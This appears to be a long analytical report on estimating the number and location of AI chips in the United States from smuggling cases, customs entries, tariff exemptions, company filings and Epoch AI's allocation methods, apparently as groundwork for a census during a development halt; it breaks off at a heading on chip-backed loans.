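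Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. It used two methods. The first adds up reported cases of diversion, which total almost 300,000 H100e, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling, giving a median of about 530,000. The second multiplies the likely number of sellers in China's gray market by how much each might sell, giving a median of about 700,000. The two medians are fairly close given how different the evidence is.

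Both routes rely on limited data. Supermicro and Megaspeed account for about 90% of the computing power in the reported cases, and the allegations in both are unproven. Epoch AI also has to guess what share of diversion becomes known. Its median guess is 25%, with a 90% range of 10% to 80%, and this share is the largest source of uncertainty in the first route.

How much this should reduce trust in American sale records depends on where the false entry occurred. In the Supermicro case, the alleged buyer was in Southeast Asia. A census of chips in the United States would have correctly left those servers out, whether they were in Southeast Asia or China. Most of the known diversion follows this pattern. Epoch AI thinks most smuggled chips went through server assemblers or smaller cloud companies based in Asia, and assumes that none came from Nvidia's largest customers.

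Epoch AI's list of cases does include three companies based in the United States: Hao Global in Texas, ALX Solutions in California and Janford Realtor in Florida. Together they account for about 3,500 H100e, or just over 1% of the list's total. In another 2026 case, prosecutors charged two US citizens who seem to be executives of IT suppliers, along with a Hong Kong national, with conspiring to send servers to China through a company in Thailand. In CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*, Nvidia said the would-be smugglers failed its checks and received no GPUs from it. An American reseller could buy chips domestically and then secretly export them.

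Even on extreme assumptions, recording smuggled chips as domestic sales would inflate the national total only modestly. If the United States had 72% of the 20 million H100e sold worldwide, it had about 14 million at the end of 2025. If sellers had recorded all 660,000 smuggled H100e as domestic sales, that total would be too high by less than 5%. At the top of Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips, the error would be about 11%. The real error is probably far smaller, because few of the known smuggling cases began with a domestic buyer.

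An American company now has little reason to lie to its supplier about which of its buildings a rack is going to, but a company that wanted to keep training in secret during a halt would have a strong reason to. False delivery addresses and relabeled replicas could work in Texas as well as in Southeast Asia. The accuracy of domestic invoices today is therefore only weak evidence of how accurate they would be under a halt.

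### Resale, leasing and retirement

Once the first owner sells a chip, the original invoice lists the wrong holder. The resale creates a new invoice, but only the new buyer and seller need to have it. Nvidia and the server maker may learn of the sale only if the new owner asks for support. Large orders sometimes get more scrutiny. Epoch AI describes a $120 million order in China that was big enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia staff to check that the customer had installed the equipment properly. A sale of a few used racks between two small American companies is unlikely to get the same scrutiny.

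When chips are leased, the invoice may correctly list their owner without showing who controls them. The buyer could be a leasing company or a special-purpose vehicle, which is a company that investors set up to hold particular assets. For example, outside investors own part of Colossus 2, but Epoch AI assigns all of its chips to xAI for simplicity. That is reasonable for estimating who controls computing power, but a halt census would also have to identify the operator from the lease or the site.

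Under its newer agreements with AI cloud companies, Nvidia sells them hardware and commits to renting computing power from them. These rental commitments came to $36 billion in July 2026. A cloud company can stop supplying Nvidia and rent the capacity to someone else at a better price. Its purchase invoice remains correct whoever rents the capacity, but a census that also counted the capacity in Nvidia's rental contracts would count the same chips twice.

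A chip may be retired without leaving any sale document. Nvidia chips typically last three to six years, according to You and colleagues, but a total built only from past sales would never fall as chips are retired. The error is still small, but the large shipments of 2024 and 2025 will start to reach the lower end of that range in 2027. Age is also an unreliable sign that a chip is gone. Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave retired half of its 2022 chips within about a year, but expects it to keep its later ones running because demand for older models is strong. A chip in a storeroom may still work, so a census should ask for a resale invoice or proof of destruction before removing it from the count.

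## What import records show about chips entering the country

Nearly every AI chip in an American data center has passed through US customs, because nearly all advanced AI chips come from packaging plants in Taiwan. The chips arrive alone, on circuit boards or inside finished servers. The importer must file a customs entry for them, even though selling them inside the country doesn't require an export license. The number of chips imported, minus the number that leave again, should therefore be close to the number sold domestically.

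The published figures are mostly in dollars, but a census needs the number of chips. According to Hsiao's *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (2026), computer processing units worth $143.2 billion entered the United States in the first half of 2026, or about $24 billion a month. Readers can't tell from that total how many AI chips were inside the machines.

Trade statistics classify products by the form they take when they cross the border. A rack assembled in Mexico counts as a computer, and the dozens of AI chips inside it don't appear separately. In *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?*, Miller (2025) estimates that the United States used about $156 billion of chips of all kinds in 2024. It produced about $68 billion and imported only $40 billion as chips, so roughly $50 billion must have arrived inside other goods. The estimate is rough because Miller infers American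 chip use partly from the country's share of the world economy, but counting only chip imports would clearly miss a large share of the chips entering the country.

### What a customs entry contains

Importers, or the brokers they hire, file the entry with US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which uses it to collect duties. These are the fields that matter most for counting chips:

| Field | What the importer reports | What a halt census could take from it |
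|---|---|---|
| Importer of record | Company responsible for the entry and the duty | A buyer, who may be a server maker or distributor |
| Ultimate consignee | US recipient of the goods, with an address | First known location, perhaps a warehouse |
| Tariff code | Ten-digit product code and a short description | Kind of machine, but rarely the chip model |
| Quantity | Number, in the unit that the code prescribes | Number of servers, racks or boards |
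| Value | Price of the goods in dollars | A rough number of chips, given a price per chip |
| Country of origin | Country of manufacture under customs rules | Part of the route |
| Dates | Dates of import and entry | Earliest date of use in the United States |

A customs entry has no field for the chip's operator or status, and the usefulness of its other fields depends on where the chips are assembled into a rack. Suppose a cloud company wants a rack of 72 chips for its data center in Texas. If a server maker in California imports the bare processors and builds the rack, the entry lists the server maker and its plant, and the rack's later trip to Texas leaves no customs record. If a plant in Mexico builds the rack and the cloud company imports it, the entry might list the cloud company and the address of its data center. This gives a better location for the chips but a less precise count,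 since the entry may record one rack instead of 72 chips.

The commercial invoice for a customs entry usually lists the model and quantity of the goods. Importers generally must keep such documents for five years. In December 2026, the required records go back to December 2021, which covers almost all of the AI chips now in use.

### Public totals and confidential entries

The Census Bureau adds up customs entries and publishes monthly totals of value and, for many products, quantity, by product code and country. Outside researchers work from these totals, which do not include company names. The individual entries are confidential, so only Customs and Border Protection and other agencies with access can see who imported what.

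Anyone can buy data from the cargo manifests of ships that arrive in American ports, but expensive electronics usually come by plane from Taiwan or by truck from Mexico. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, ran into similar gaps when it looked for diverted chips. It considers its findings an underestimate because it analyzed six months of government records and counted only chips that the documents mentioned explicitly.

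A government with access to the import entries could total each company's imports, pick out the few dozen largest importers, and ask them for the invoices. Outside researchers have only the monthly totals, so they have to estimate what share of each product code is AI hardware, how many chips the money bought, and where the chips went next.

### Codes that mix AI servers with other machines

The first six digits of a tariff code are the same in most countries, which lets researchers compare national figures. In the Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*, staff measure trade in AI hardware by adding up three codes:

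| Code | What it covers | AI hardware likely to be in it | Other goods in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | Processing units | AI servers and racks | Ordinary servers and desktop computers |
| 8471.80 | Other units of computers | GPU cards | Ordinary graphics cards |
| 8473.30 | Parts and accessories | Circuit boards with GPUs | Memory modules and other parts |

The staff warn that the sum can be too high, because all three codes include products unrelated to AI, or too low, because some AI hardware falls under other codes. For example, a bare processor normally falls under heading 8542, which covers integrated circuits, so the sum could leave out processors that a server maker in California imports and mounts itself.

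The share of ordinary machines in these codes also changes over time. In July 2025, US imports under the three codes were 3.6 times the monthly average for 2022, a year that mostly preceded the AI boom. If imports of ordinary machines had stayed at the full 2022 level, they would have made up about half of the total in January 2025 but only 28% in July. Subtracting the same percentage every month would therefore give the wrong growth rate for AI hardware, even if that percentage were right on average.

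### How trade values become shares of compute

Epoch AI published its 72% estimate of the American share of compute with its AI Chip Imports explorer, which it launched in October 2026 and updated on November 12. The explorer combines customs records with domestic production data to account for chips that China makes itself. Because packaging is so concentrated in Taiwan, researchers can trace chips outward from there.

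An estimate of this kind has to turn dollars into chips and then work out where the chips ended up. The following figures are invented, and they show the steps in a simplified form:

| Step | United States | Mexico | China | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of Taiwan's exports | $50 billion | $25 billion | $5 billion | $20 billion |
| Subtract a fifth for ordinary machines | $40 billion | $20 billion | $4 billion | $16 billion |
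| Divide by $40,000 per H100e | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| Move 90% of Mexico's chips to the US | 1,450,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| Add chips that China makes itself | 1,450,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 | 400,000 |
| Share of the total | 69% | 2% | 10% | 19% |

An error in the assumed price changes the shares much less than the counts. If the true price were $80,000 per H100e, the American count would fall by half, to 725,000, but the American share would fall only from 69% to 66%, because the same error affects every importing country. A halt census needs the count, so Epoch AI's success in estimating a national share would not by itself make imports a good basis for one.

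Shipments through third countries affect the shares more. If the analyst counted all of Mexico's chips as staying in Mexico, the American share in the example would be 48%. Mexican trade data can show how much hardware moves on to the United States, but they use the same broad codes.

The price per H100e also differs from country to country, because countries buy different chips. Going by the Chinese shares that 何 reported, the average chip in China has about half the computing power of the average chip elsewhere, so applying one conversion to every country would overestimate China's computing power.

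Before these adjustments, the United States accounted for 49% of the world's imports by value under the Federal Reserve's three codes in July 2025, compared with 19% for China and Hong Kong and 7% for Mexico. The American share is far below 72%, partly because the world total includes ordinary machines and counts some hardware once in Mexico and again in the United States.

### Values, machines and chips

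Imports from Mexico are a good example of how badly both values and quantities can track the number of chips. CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade group that opposes the tariffs, uses Census Bureau data on "digital processing units," the category that includes servers:

| Period | Change in units from Mexico | Change in value |
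|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | Down 9% | Average value per unit up 3.5-fold |
| January to August 2026, compared with a year earlier | Down 24% | Total value more than doubled |

Together, the figures in the first row imply that total value roughly tripled while the number of machines fell. The average value per unit rose more than 2.6-fold in 2026 alone.

CCIA concludes that servers are becoming more expensive and that Mexico is not sending more of them. That may be true, but it doesn't mean that fewer chips are arriving. Nine hundred servers with eight chips each contain 7,200 chips, the same number as 100 racks with 72 chips each. If buyers switched from the servers to the racks, the number of units imported would fall by almost 90% while the number of chips stayed the same. Import value would then be a better guide, but it would also rise if the same chips cost more.

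Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud provider that had some of its chips go missing, is a test case for converting dollars into chips, because reporters have published both figures for its imports. C4ADS cites reports that the company imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025. Dividing that by the 136,000 GPUs it had reportedly imported by November 2025 gives about $34,000 per GPU, almost exactly the price of an H100 at its release. The agreement is encouraging, although the periods may not match and the hardware may have included more than GPUs. The error could be much larger for a whole country, which imports many chip models, servers and racks at different prices.

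### Chips that cross the border twice, or never

A chip can appear more than once in American import data. If a company imports a processor, sends it to Mexico for assembly and brings it back in a rack, the company files two import entries for the same processor. The analyst has to subtract the export to Mexico, which may have a different code from the returning rack.

Combining trade data from different countries can also count the same processors twice. Adding Taiwan's exports to Mexico and Mexico's exports to the United States, for example, would count many processors once as parts and again inside servers. National totals are also hard to compare. Taiwan exported $574.3 billion of goods in the first eight months of 2026, and 33.5% of that was data-processing machines (Chatterjee, 2026, *Is Taiwan's AI engine on fire?*). That is about $192 billion, or $24 billion a month, the same monthly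 rate as American imports of processing units in the first half of the year. The match is a coincidence, because Taiwan's figure covers exports to every country and the American one covers imports from every country.

Companies can store or assemble imported goods in foreign-trade zones inside the United States before the goods formally enter the American market, so a chip may arrive in the country well before it enters the market. A guide to the 2026 semiconductor tariff by the accounting firm EY (2026) advises importers of covered chips to review how they use these zones. The Census Bureau publishes one series that counts goods when they arrive in the country, including in a zone, and another that counts them when they enter the market. The first is better for counting chips in the country because it includes chips that are still in a zone.

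Making chips in the United States could cause a more serious undercount, but only if companies also package them there. If TSMC fabricates a processor in Arizona and packages it in Taiwan, the finished chip still comes back through customs. Companies already do this with other chips, and Miller notes that many of the $40 billion in chips the United States imports are American-made and returning from packaging plants abroad. As of July 2025, the country had hardly any packaging capacity of its own.

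Here is how each change in the supply chain would affect the import record:

| Fabrication | Packaging | Server assembly | What crosses the US border on the way in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Taiwan | Mexico | A finished rack |
| Taiwan | Taiwan | United States | A packaged chip or board |
| United States | Taiwan | United States | A packaged chip or board |
| Taiwan | United States | United States | An unpackaged processor, at a lower value |
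| United States | United States | United States | Perhaps only memory and other parts |

If companies assembled more servers in the United States, importers would report the chips under different codes, but the chips would still appear in import records. An import-based count would miss any chips both fabricated and packaged domestically. Production data could fill that gap, as they do for China in Epoch AI's explorer, and a government could collect them from a small number of American plants. Imports of high-bandwidth memory could provide a partial check, since each chip model needs a known amount of it.

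### Comparing two countries' figures

Every import is also another country's export, so comparing the two records can reveal errors. Trade between Taiwan and the United States is a useful baseline because neither government has an obvious reason to hide it. From January to July 2025, the totals that the two countries reported for the Federal Reserve's three codes differed by only 3.5%. The breakdown by code was very different:

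| Code | Share of US-reported imports from Taiwan | Share of Taiwan-reported exports to the US |
|---|---|---|
| 8471.50, processing units | 46% | 31% |
| 8471.80, other units | 15% | 53% |
| 8473.30, parts | 39% | 16% |

Taiwan recorded about 3.7 times as much trade under 8471.80 as the United States did. The two countries' totals agree, so the United States seems to have recorded most of this hardware under a different code. An estimate that used only one of the codes could be badly wrong. Figures for single months are also unreliable. Taiwan's total was 28% lower than the American one in January 2025 and 39% higher in February, perhaps because some goods left in one month and arrived in the next.

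The gap between Malaysia's and China's records is much larger. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Juniewicz considers this pattern consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips (*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*). This is plausible because a seller in Malaysia who breaks US export rules has a reason to hide the destination, while the buyer may have no reason to hide the import from Chinese customs.

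Malaysia was receiving enough hardware for this. Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier and $3.4 million in March 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. That month's exports were worth about half of what China recorded importing from Malaysia in two years. But Malaysia was also building large data centers of its own, so the surge doesn't show that the machines went on to China.

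Part of the gap could have innocent explanations. The Taiwan baseline shows that two countries can record the same goods under different codes, and a gap in servers alone might shrink if the comparison included parts. Countries also tend to record imports by origin and exports by destination. If a Malaysian company shipped a Malaysian-made server to Singapore and a buyer there sent it to China, China could record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia recorded an export to Singapore. Still, the Chinese figure is more than six times the Malaysian one, a wider gap than between Taiwan and the United States under any of the three codes. This gap is a good reason to investigate, but it can't establish how many chips moved or who moved them.

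The same comparison could help find racks that leave the United States without a declaration, if the buyers report them to their own customs service. It would only catch large flows, because even the 3.5% discrepancy with Taiwan would amount to 35,000 H100e per million, ten times as many as Epoch AI linked to the three American companies in its list of smuggling cases. The method also can't find chips that a company hides within the country, because no second government records them.

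### Whether the 2026 tariff creates an end-use record

The US semiconductor tariff of January 2026 could add information about what imported chips are for, which ordinary customs entries lack. President Trump signed the proclamation on January 14 under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which lets presidents restrict imports on national security grounds. It took effect the next day and set a 25% duty on certain advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Proclamation invoking Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act*.

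The tariff uses the same three codes as the Federal Reserve and also covers products that contain the chips, according to Livingston International's *U.S. imposes 25% tariff on certain semiconductors*. But it covers much less than the codes do, because it applies only to logic chips within set ranges of performance and memory bandwidth (Stan, 2026, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*).

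Chips for US data centers are exempt from the duty, and importers claim the exemption on the customs entry. The duty has its own tariff line, 9903.79.01. *Guidance on Section 232 Semiconductor Import Duties for 2026*, from the logistics company C.H. Robinson, lists 9903.79.02 through 9903.79.09 as the lines for exempt uses, such as data centers, repairs, research and startups. An importer that claims the data center exemption therefore tells CBP what the chips are for. Because all of these lines apply to chips within the tariff's bands, they also separate AI hardware from ordinary computers, which 8471.50 can't do.

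It is less clear how much proof an importer has to file. C.H. Robinson wrote that end-use certifications "may be required," and the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) expected them to be. In January, EY was still telling companies to watch for a government notice that would set the requirements. Older tariff exemptions for farm machinery offer a precedent. According to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, CBP requires importers who claim those exemptions to keep and submit documents proving the actual end use. If CBP did the same for chips, the documents would probably have to identify the data center or its operator, which would be far more useful than the tariff line alone.

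Even without a certificate, an exempt entry would list the importer, consignee, value, quantity and date, and include a claim that the goods were going to an American data center. A government could sort the entries by importer to get a list of companies to question. Importers have a reason to claim the exemption, since the duty on $3 million of covered servers would be $750,000. This also gives them a motive to misstate the end use, so the government would have to check some of the claims.

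The biggest gap is in which chips the tariff covers. Its bands have upper and lower limits, so a chip more powerful than the H200 can fall outside them. If Nvidia's Blackwell chips do, their importers don't need to claim an exemption or report an end use. Hsiao says $143.2 billion of processing units entered almost untaxed because of the data center exemption, but the tariff may never have applied to some of them.

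The exemption also covers only data centers above 100 megawatts, according to CCIA. A site just below that limit could have about 90,000 H100e, at the ratio of computing power to electrical capacity that Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI at the end of 2025. Importers would owe the duty on covered chips for such a site unless another exemption applied, and some of the other exemptions are vague. Troutman Pepper Locke points out that the proclamation does not define "non-data-center consumer applications," and Baker McKenzie (2026), another law firm, found no details on how the exemption for building up the US technology supply chain would work.

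The tariff also provides no information about earlier imports, and companies had sold almost half of the world's AI compute before it began. The government doesn't refund this duty when goods leave the country, so importers have no reason to file the refund claims that link imports of other goods to later exports.

The data center exemption may not last. The Commerce Department was due to report on it by July 1, 2026, but had published nothing by late August, according to Stan. On October 23, CCIA still described the exemption as under review. The administration was reportedly working on a wider tariff that would cover data center servers. According to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wants a broad tariff that exempts companies committed to manufacturing in the United States.

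The design of that tariff would determine whether customs records became more useful for a census. If it covered all AI servers and kept the exemption for data centers, importers would have to declare an end use for almost every AI server entering the country. If it instead exempted companies based on their factories, importers would only have to show that they qualified, and CBP might never learn where the servers were going.

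## What company accounts and loan documents reveal about chip holdings

Company accounts can show roughly what a company has spent on computing, and occasionally how much power its data centers can draw. They almost never give the address where the chips run, and they rarely give the number of chips, so researchers estimate that number from spending or power capacity. For CoreWeave, which does little besides rent out Nvidia chips, the estimate is probably within about 15% of the true number. For Google and Amazon, the same methods give a much wider range.

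### What securities filings contain

Companies publicly traded in the United States file an annual report (Form 10-K) and three quarterly reports (Form 10-Q) with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A company going public files a registration statement, usually a Form S-1, which includes its prospectus. Most neoclouds are private and file none of these.

Nvidia's report for the quarter to July 26, 2026 contains the main kinds of information that bear on chips:

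| Disclosure | Example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue by segment | $88.3 billion from compute and networking | Chip models and numbers |
| Revenue by region | $60.1 billion from the United States | Where the chips went |
| Large customers | One direct customer with 16% of revenue | The customer's name |
| Capital spending | $4.4 billion in six months | How much went to chips |
| Leases | $25 billion of data center leases for its own use that have not begun | Addresses |
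| Purchase commitments | $279 billion for supply and capacity | How many chips this will produce |

Accounting rules require a company to disclose that a customer provides 10% or more of its revenue, but not to name the customer. In Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026), two direct customers account for 22% and 14% of the year's revenue, or about $48 billion and $30 billion.

Nvidia's annual report also breaks down property and equipment by country, with $5.1 billion in the United States, $3.2 billion in Taiwan and $1.5 billion in Israel. US accounting rules generally require other listed companies to separate their domestic and foreign assets. For an owner such as Google, this split is a better guide to where chips are used than any revenue figure. But the total includes land and buildings as well as chips, and it falls as equipment ages. If a company writes off a $30,000 chip evenly over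 six years, its book value is $15,000 after three, although the chip still does the same work.

### What "US revenue" means

Nvidia defines its US revenue by the direct customer's headquarters, not by where the invoice goes or where the chips run.

Nvidia adopted this definition in the third quarter of its 2026 fiscal year. Before that, it used the customer's billing location. For the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, it originally reported $61.3 billion of US revenue, and the new definition raised the figure to $77.5 billion for the same sales. Much of the difference probably came from the $23.7 billion that Nvidia had originally attributed to Singapore, where customers centralized their invoicing but Nvidia shipped very little.

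The current definition can also give a misleading picture from one quarter to the next. Subtracting the July quarter from Nvidia's half-year totals gives the April quarter:

| Headquarters of direct customer | Quarter to April 2026 | Quarter to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $63.8 billion (78%) | $60.1 billion (62%) |
| Taiwan | $12.0 billion (15%) | $27.0 billion (28%) |
| China, including Hong Kong | $4.6 billion (6%) | $7.9 billion (8%) |
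| Other | $1.3 billion (2%) | $1.3 billion (1%) |

The American share fell by 16 percentage points in three months, probably because Taiwanese server makers bought a larger share of the chips directly, including chips for American sites. It's unlikely that so many planned data centers moved abroad in that time.

The Chinese figure, $7.9 billion, is just as hard to interpret. Nvidia had licenses to sell some H200s to customers in China, but these shipments made up less than 1% of its data center revenue in the July quarter, or under $0.9 billion. Most of the $7.9 billion must have come from something else, such as gaming hardware or servers for data centers outside China.

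Nvidia gives one figure for the end customers who buy through server makers. It estimates that those based in the United States and Europe accounted for 76% of its fiscal 2026 data center revenue from Taiwanese companies. This implies that most of the hardware didn't stay with Taiwanese owners. But the figure doesn't separate the United States from Europe, and a customer based in the United States could still install the chips in another country, such as Finland.

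### How Epoch AI assigns Nvidia chips to hyperscalers

Epoch AI can't look up how many Nvidia chips Microsoft or Meta owns, so it splits Nvidia's total chip sales among the owners. It calculates that total by dividing Nvidia's AI chip revenue by estimated average prices, according to *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025). Any error in the revenue or the prices therefore carries over to every owner's count.

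The next input is Nvidia's statements about its largest customers as a group. Through most of 2025, Nvidia attributed about half of its data center revenue to "large cloud service providers," which Epoch AI takes to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. For the quarter to January 2026, it attributed slightly over half to its top five, which included Meta. The percentages are nearly the same, but the second includes Meta, so the original four companies' share must have fallen.

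To split the group's share among companies, Epoch AI uses estimates from Bloomberg's analysts and the research firm Omdia. Bloomberg gives shares of Nvidia's total revenue, so Epoch AI converts them by assuming that data centers provided 88% of that total. For example, a 19% share of total revenue becomes about 21% of data center revenue. The estimates compare as follows:

| Company | Bloomberg: share of total revenue | Omdia: chips bought in 2024 | Epoch AI: share of data center revenue, 2024 | Epoch AI: same, 2025 |
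|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 19% | 485,000 | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 9.3% | 224,000 | 11% | 13% |
| Amazon | 7.5% | 196,000 | 8% | 9% |
| Google | 5.6% | 169,000 | 8% | 9% |
| Oracle | No estimate | 125,000 | About 5% | 7–8% |

The analysts' figures end in late 2024 or early 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024. Epoch AI therefore uses capital spending to update the shares. Meta's capital spending was $72 billion in 2025, and Nvidia's data center revenue for roughly the same period was $193.7 billion. If Meta had still accounted for 11% of that revenue, it would have paid Nvidia about $21 billion, or 30% of its capital spending. That percentage would be no higher than in 2024, which seems wrong for a company that was rapidly expanding its AI data centers. A 13% share implies $25 billion, or 35% of capital spending.

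This reasoning supports a higher number for Meta, but it can't establish 13% rather than 12% or 15%, because Meta could have spent more of its budget on buildings that year. The share spent on buildings affects these estimates. Oracle, for example, leases its data centers and says that the "vast majority" of its capital spending goes to equipment, so Epoch AI gives it a larger share of Nvidia's sales than its total spending would suggest.

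Epoch AI leaves out the weaker chips Nvidia designed for China and assumes that hyperscalers buy the same mix of the remaining models as everyone else.

### Correcting for lower prices

Large buyers get discounts, so a hyperscaler that accounts for 10% of Nvidia's revenue buys slightly more than 10% of its chips. Epoch AI corrects for this with a simple formula.

Let P be the price that other customers pay, d the hyperscalers' discount and h their share of the chips. Hyperscalers pay P(1 − d) per chip, and the average price across the market is:

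hP(1 − d) + (1 − h)P = P(1 − hd)

Dividing a hyperscaler's spending by this average gives too few chips. To correct the count, multiply it by the average price divided by the hyperscaler's price:

(1 − hd) / (1 − d)

Epoch AI sets h at about 0.5. It takes d from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which reports that hyperscalers pay 5% to 10% less than neoclouds for Nvidia servers. For a company with 21% of the revenue, the correction works out like this:

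| Discount | Correction | Chips per million sold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 210,000 |
| 5% | 0.975 / 0.95 = 1.026 | About 216,000 |
| 10% | 0.95 / 0.90 = 1.056 | About 222,000 |

Strictly, h is a share of chips, while Nvidia discloses a share of revenue. If 50% is the revenue share, the correction for a 10% discount is 1.053 instead of 1.056, which makes no practical difference.

The uncertainty in the revenue shares matters much more. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon and Google each accounted for about 9% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025, and considers a share as low as 5% or as high as 15% unlikely. Out of a million chips, those low and high shares would be 50,000 and 150,000 chips.

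### Checking the allocation

Companies occasionally publish figures useful for checking these shares. In January 2024 Meta said it planned to buy 340,000 Hopper GPUs that year. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 2.7 million, so Meta's share would have been 12.5%, close to analysts' figure of 11%. But Meta never confirmed that it bought that many.

A share of 7% to 8% implies that Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100e in the first three quarters of 2025. Its largest site, in Abilene, Texas, had about 250,000 installed by September. The other half would be chips awaiting installation and chips for Oracle's other customers. That is plausible, but the Abilene figure would also fit a share a few points higher or lower.

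Reported deal values are a less reliable check. The Financial Times wrote in 2025 that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 Nvidia chips for Abilene, or $100,000 per chip. Epoch AI estimates the cost at under $50,000 per chip, including the rack and networking. Dividing $40 billion by that estimate would give about twice the reported number of chips. The $40 billion may include other equipment or a later expansion.

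A halt census could use this allocation to check whether the chip count a company reported was believable. A hyperscaler that reported half of its estimated chips would have to explain the gap, but one that left out 10% might not stand out. The allocation also covers a company's chips worldwide, not just those in the United States. Epoch AI can't break down the ownership of roughly a quarter of all Nvidia computing power, which probably belongs in large part to neoclouds.

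### CoreWeave, step by step

CoreWeave is much easier to estimate because it has disclosed both chips and power. Its S-1 of March 2025 gives these year-end figures:

| Year | GPUs | Power capacity | Average per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17,000 | 10 MW | 588 W |
| 2023 | 53,000 | 70 MW | 1,321 W |
| 2024 | 250,000 | 360 MW | 1,440 W |

CoreWeave's power per GPU rose because it had many lower-power cards in 2022 and began adding H100s in 2023. To find the power each newer chip needs, Epoch AI looks only at what CoreWeave added in 2024, which was 197,000 GPUs and 290 MW, or 1,472 W per GPU. Nearly all of the added GPUs were H100s or H200s, which draw up to 700 W themselves. The rest goes to other server parts, networking and similar equipment.

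Epoch AI checked this against the hardware's specifications. An H100 server is rated at 1,275 W per GPU, or 1,454 W with a 14% allowance for other computing equipment. The close match supports Epoch AI's assumption that CoreWeave's capacity figures cover only computing equipment, not cooling.

In 2025 CoreWeave stopped giving GPU counts in its quarterly results but continued to report its power capacity:

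| Quarter of 2025 | Capacity at end | Added | Assumed time from sale to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 420 MW | 60 MW | 1 quarter |
| Second | 470 MW | 50 MW | 1 quarter |
| Third | 590 MW | 120 MW | 0.8 quarters |
| Fourth | 850 MW | 260 MW | 0.4 quarters |

Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave bought the same mix of chip models as Nvidia's other customers outside China. The last column determines which quarter's mix to use. A B200 requires about 2,080 W and a B300 about 2,258 W, so the 260 MW added in the fourth quarter could run about 125,000 B200s or 115,000 B300s.

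About 247,000 new GPUs were added over the year, bringing the total in operation to 497,000. The new chips are much more powerful than the old ones, so the fleet comes to about 781,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 758,000 to 805,000. Including chips that were waiting for power, Epoch AI estimates 520,000 GPUs, or 852,000 H100e. It lists the waiting chips as 79,000 GPUs, but the two GPU totals differ by only about 23,000. The 79,000 figure would make more sense in H100e.

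The interval for the running fleet is only about 3% on either side, which is probably too narrow. It allows for errors in Nvidia's sales mix, the installation delay and the power needed by the newer chips, but not for CoreWeave buying a different mix from everyone else. The 490 MW of capacity CoreWeave added in 2025 would have run about 333,000 chips if they were all H100s, or 217,000 if they were all B300s. Neither extreme is realistic, but even a moderate difference in mix could move the total by more than 3%.

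One of Epoch AI's two further checks compares its estimate of CoreWeave's chips with the company's revenue. At $2 an hour and 80% utilization, the 250,000 older GPUs would earn about $3.5 billion a year. Adding the chips that came online during 2025, at $3 an hour for B200s and B300s, raises the estimate to $4.93 billion. CoreWeave reported $5.1 billion. The close match rules out a very large error, but the prices and utilization are assumptions. Raising utilization to 90% would add about $0.6 billion.

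The other check estimates CoreWeave's chip count from its power supply. Epoch AI estimates that Abilene had 590 MW for computing equipment and about 510,000 H100e in March 2026, or 864 H100e per megawatt. At that ratio, CoreWeave's 850 MW would power 734,000 H100e, only 6% below the main estimate.

This agreement is weaker than it looks because Abilene uses Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which provide more computing power per megawatt than the H100s that made up half of CoreWeave's fleet. Applying Abilene's ratio only to the 490 MW that CoreWeave added in 2025 gives about 423,000 H100e. Adding the roughly 249,000 older chips brings the total to 672,000, 14% below Epoch AI's estimate. Abilene may have had unused capacity in March, which would make its ratio too low. Otherwise, Epoch AI's total for CoreWeave may be somewhat too high.

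A range of 670,000 to 800,000 H100e is good for a count made entirely from public documents. But the count doesn't show where the chips are, and CoreWeave also runs data centers in Europe, so the total can't be treated as a count of chips in the United States.

### Why Google and Amazon are harder

The CoreWeave method depends on three conditions: nearly all of the company's equipment is for AI, nearly all of its chips come from Nvidia, and it once published a GPU count that can be used to calibrate the power figures. Google and Amazon meet none of them.

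Google's capital spending of about $90 billion in 2025 covered Nvidia GPUs, TPUs, ordinary servers and buildings, and Google doesn't publish the split. Amazon spent more, but a large minority went to warehouses and other retail infrastructure.

Even if Amazon disclosed how much it spent on AI chips, the number of chips would depend on which kind it bought. SemiAnalysis estimates that a Trainium2 costs Amazon about $4,000, while You and colleagues put the price of an H100 at more than $20,000:

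| Chip | Number for $1 billion | Computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Trainium2 | 250,000 | About 165,000 H100e |
| H100 | Fewer than 50,000 | Fewer than 50,000 H100e |

The same budget could therefore buy over three times as much computing power, so Epoch AI estimates chip holdings from capital spending mainly for Microsoft and Meta, which rely mostly on Nvidia. For custom chips, it starts from suppliers' accounts and known data centers.

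Some companies volunteer a total. Tesla told investors it had 120,000 H100 equivalents for AI training at the end of September 2025. It didn't explain how it calculated that figure, and no rule requires it to update the number.

### Loans with chips as collateral

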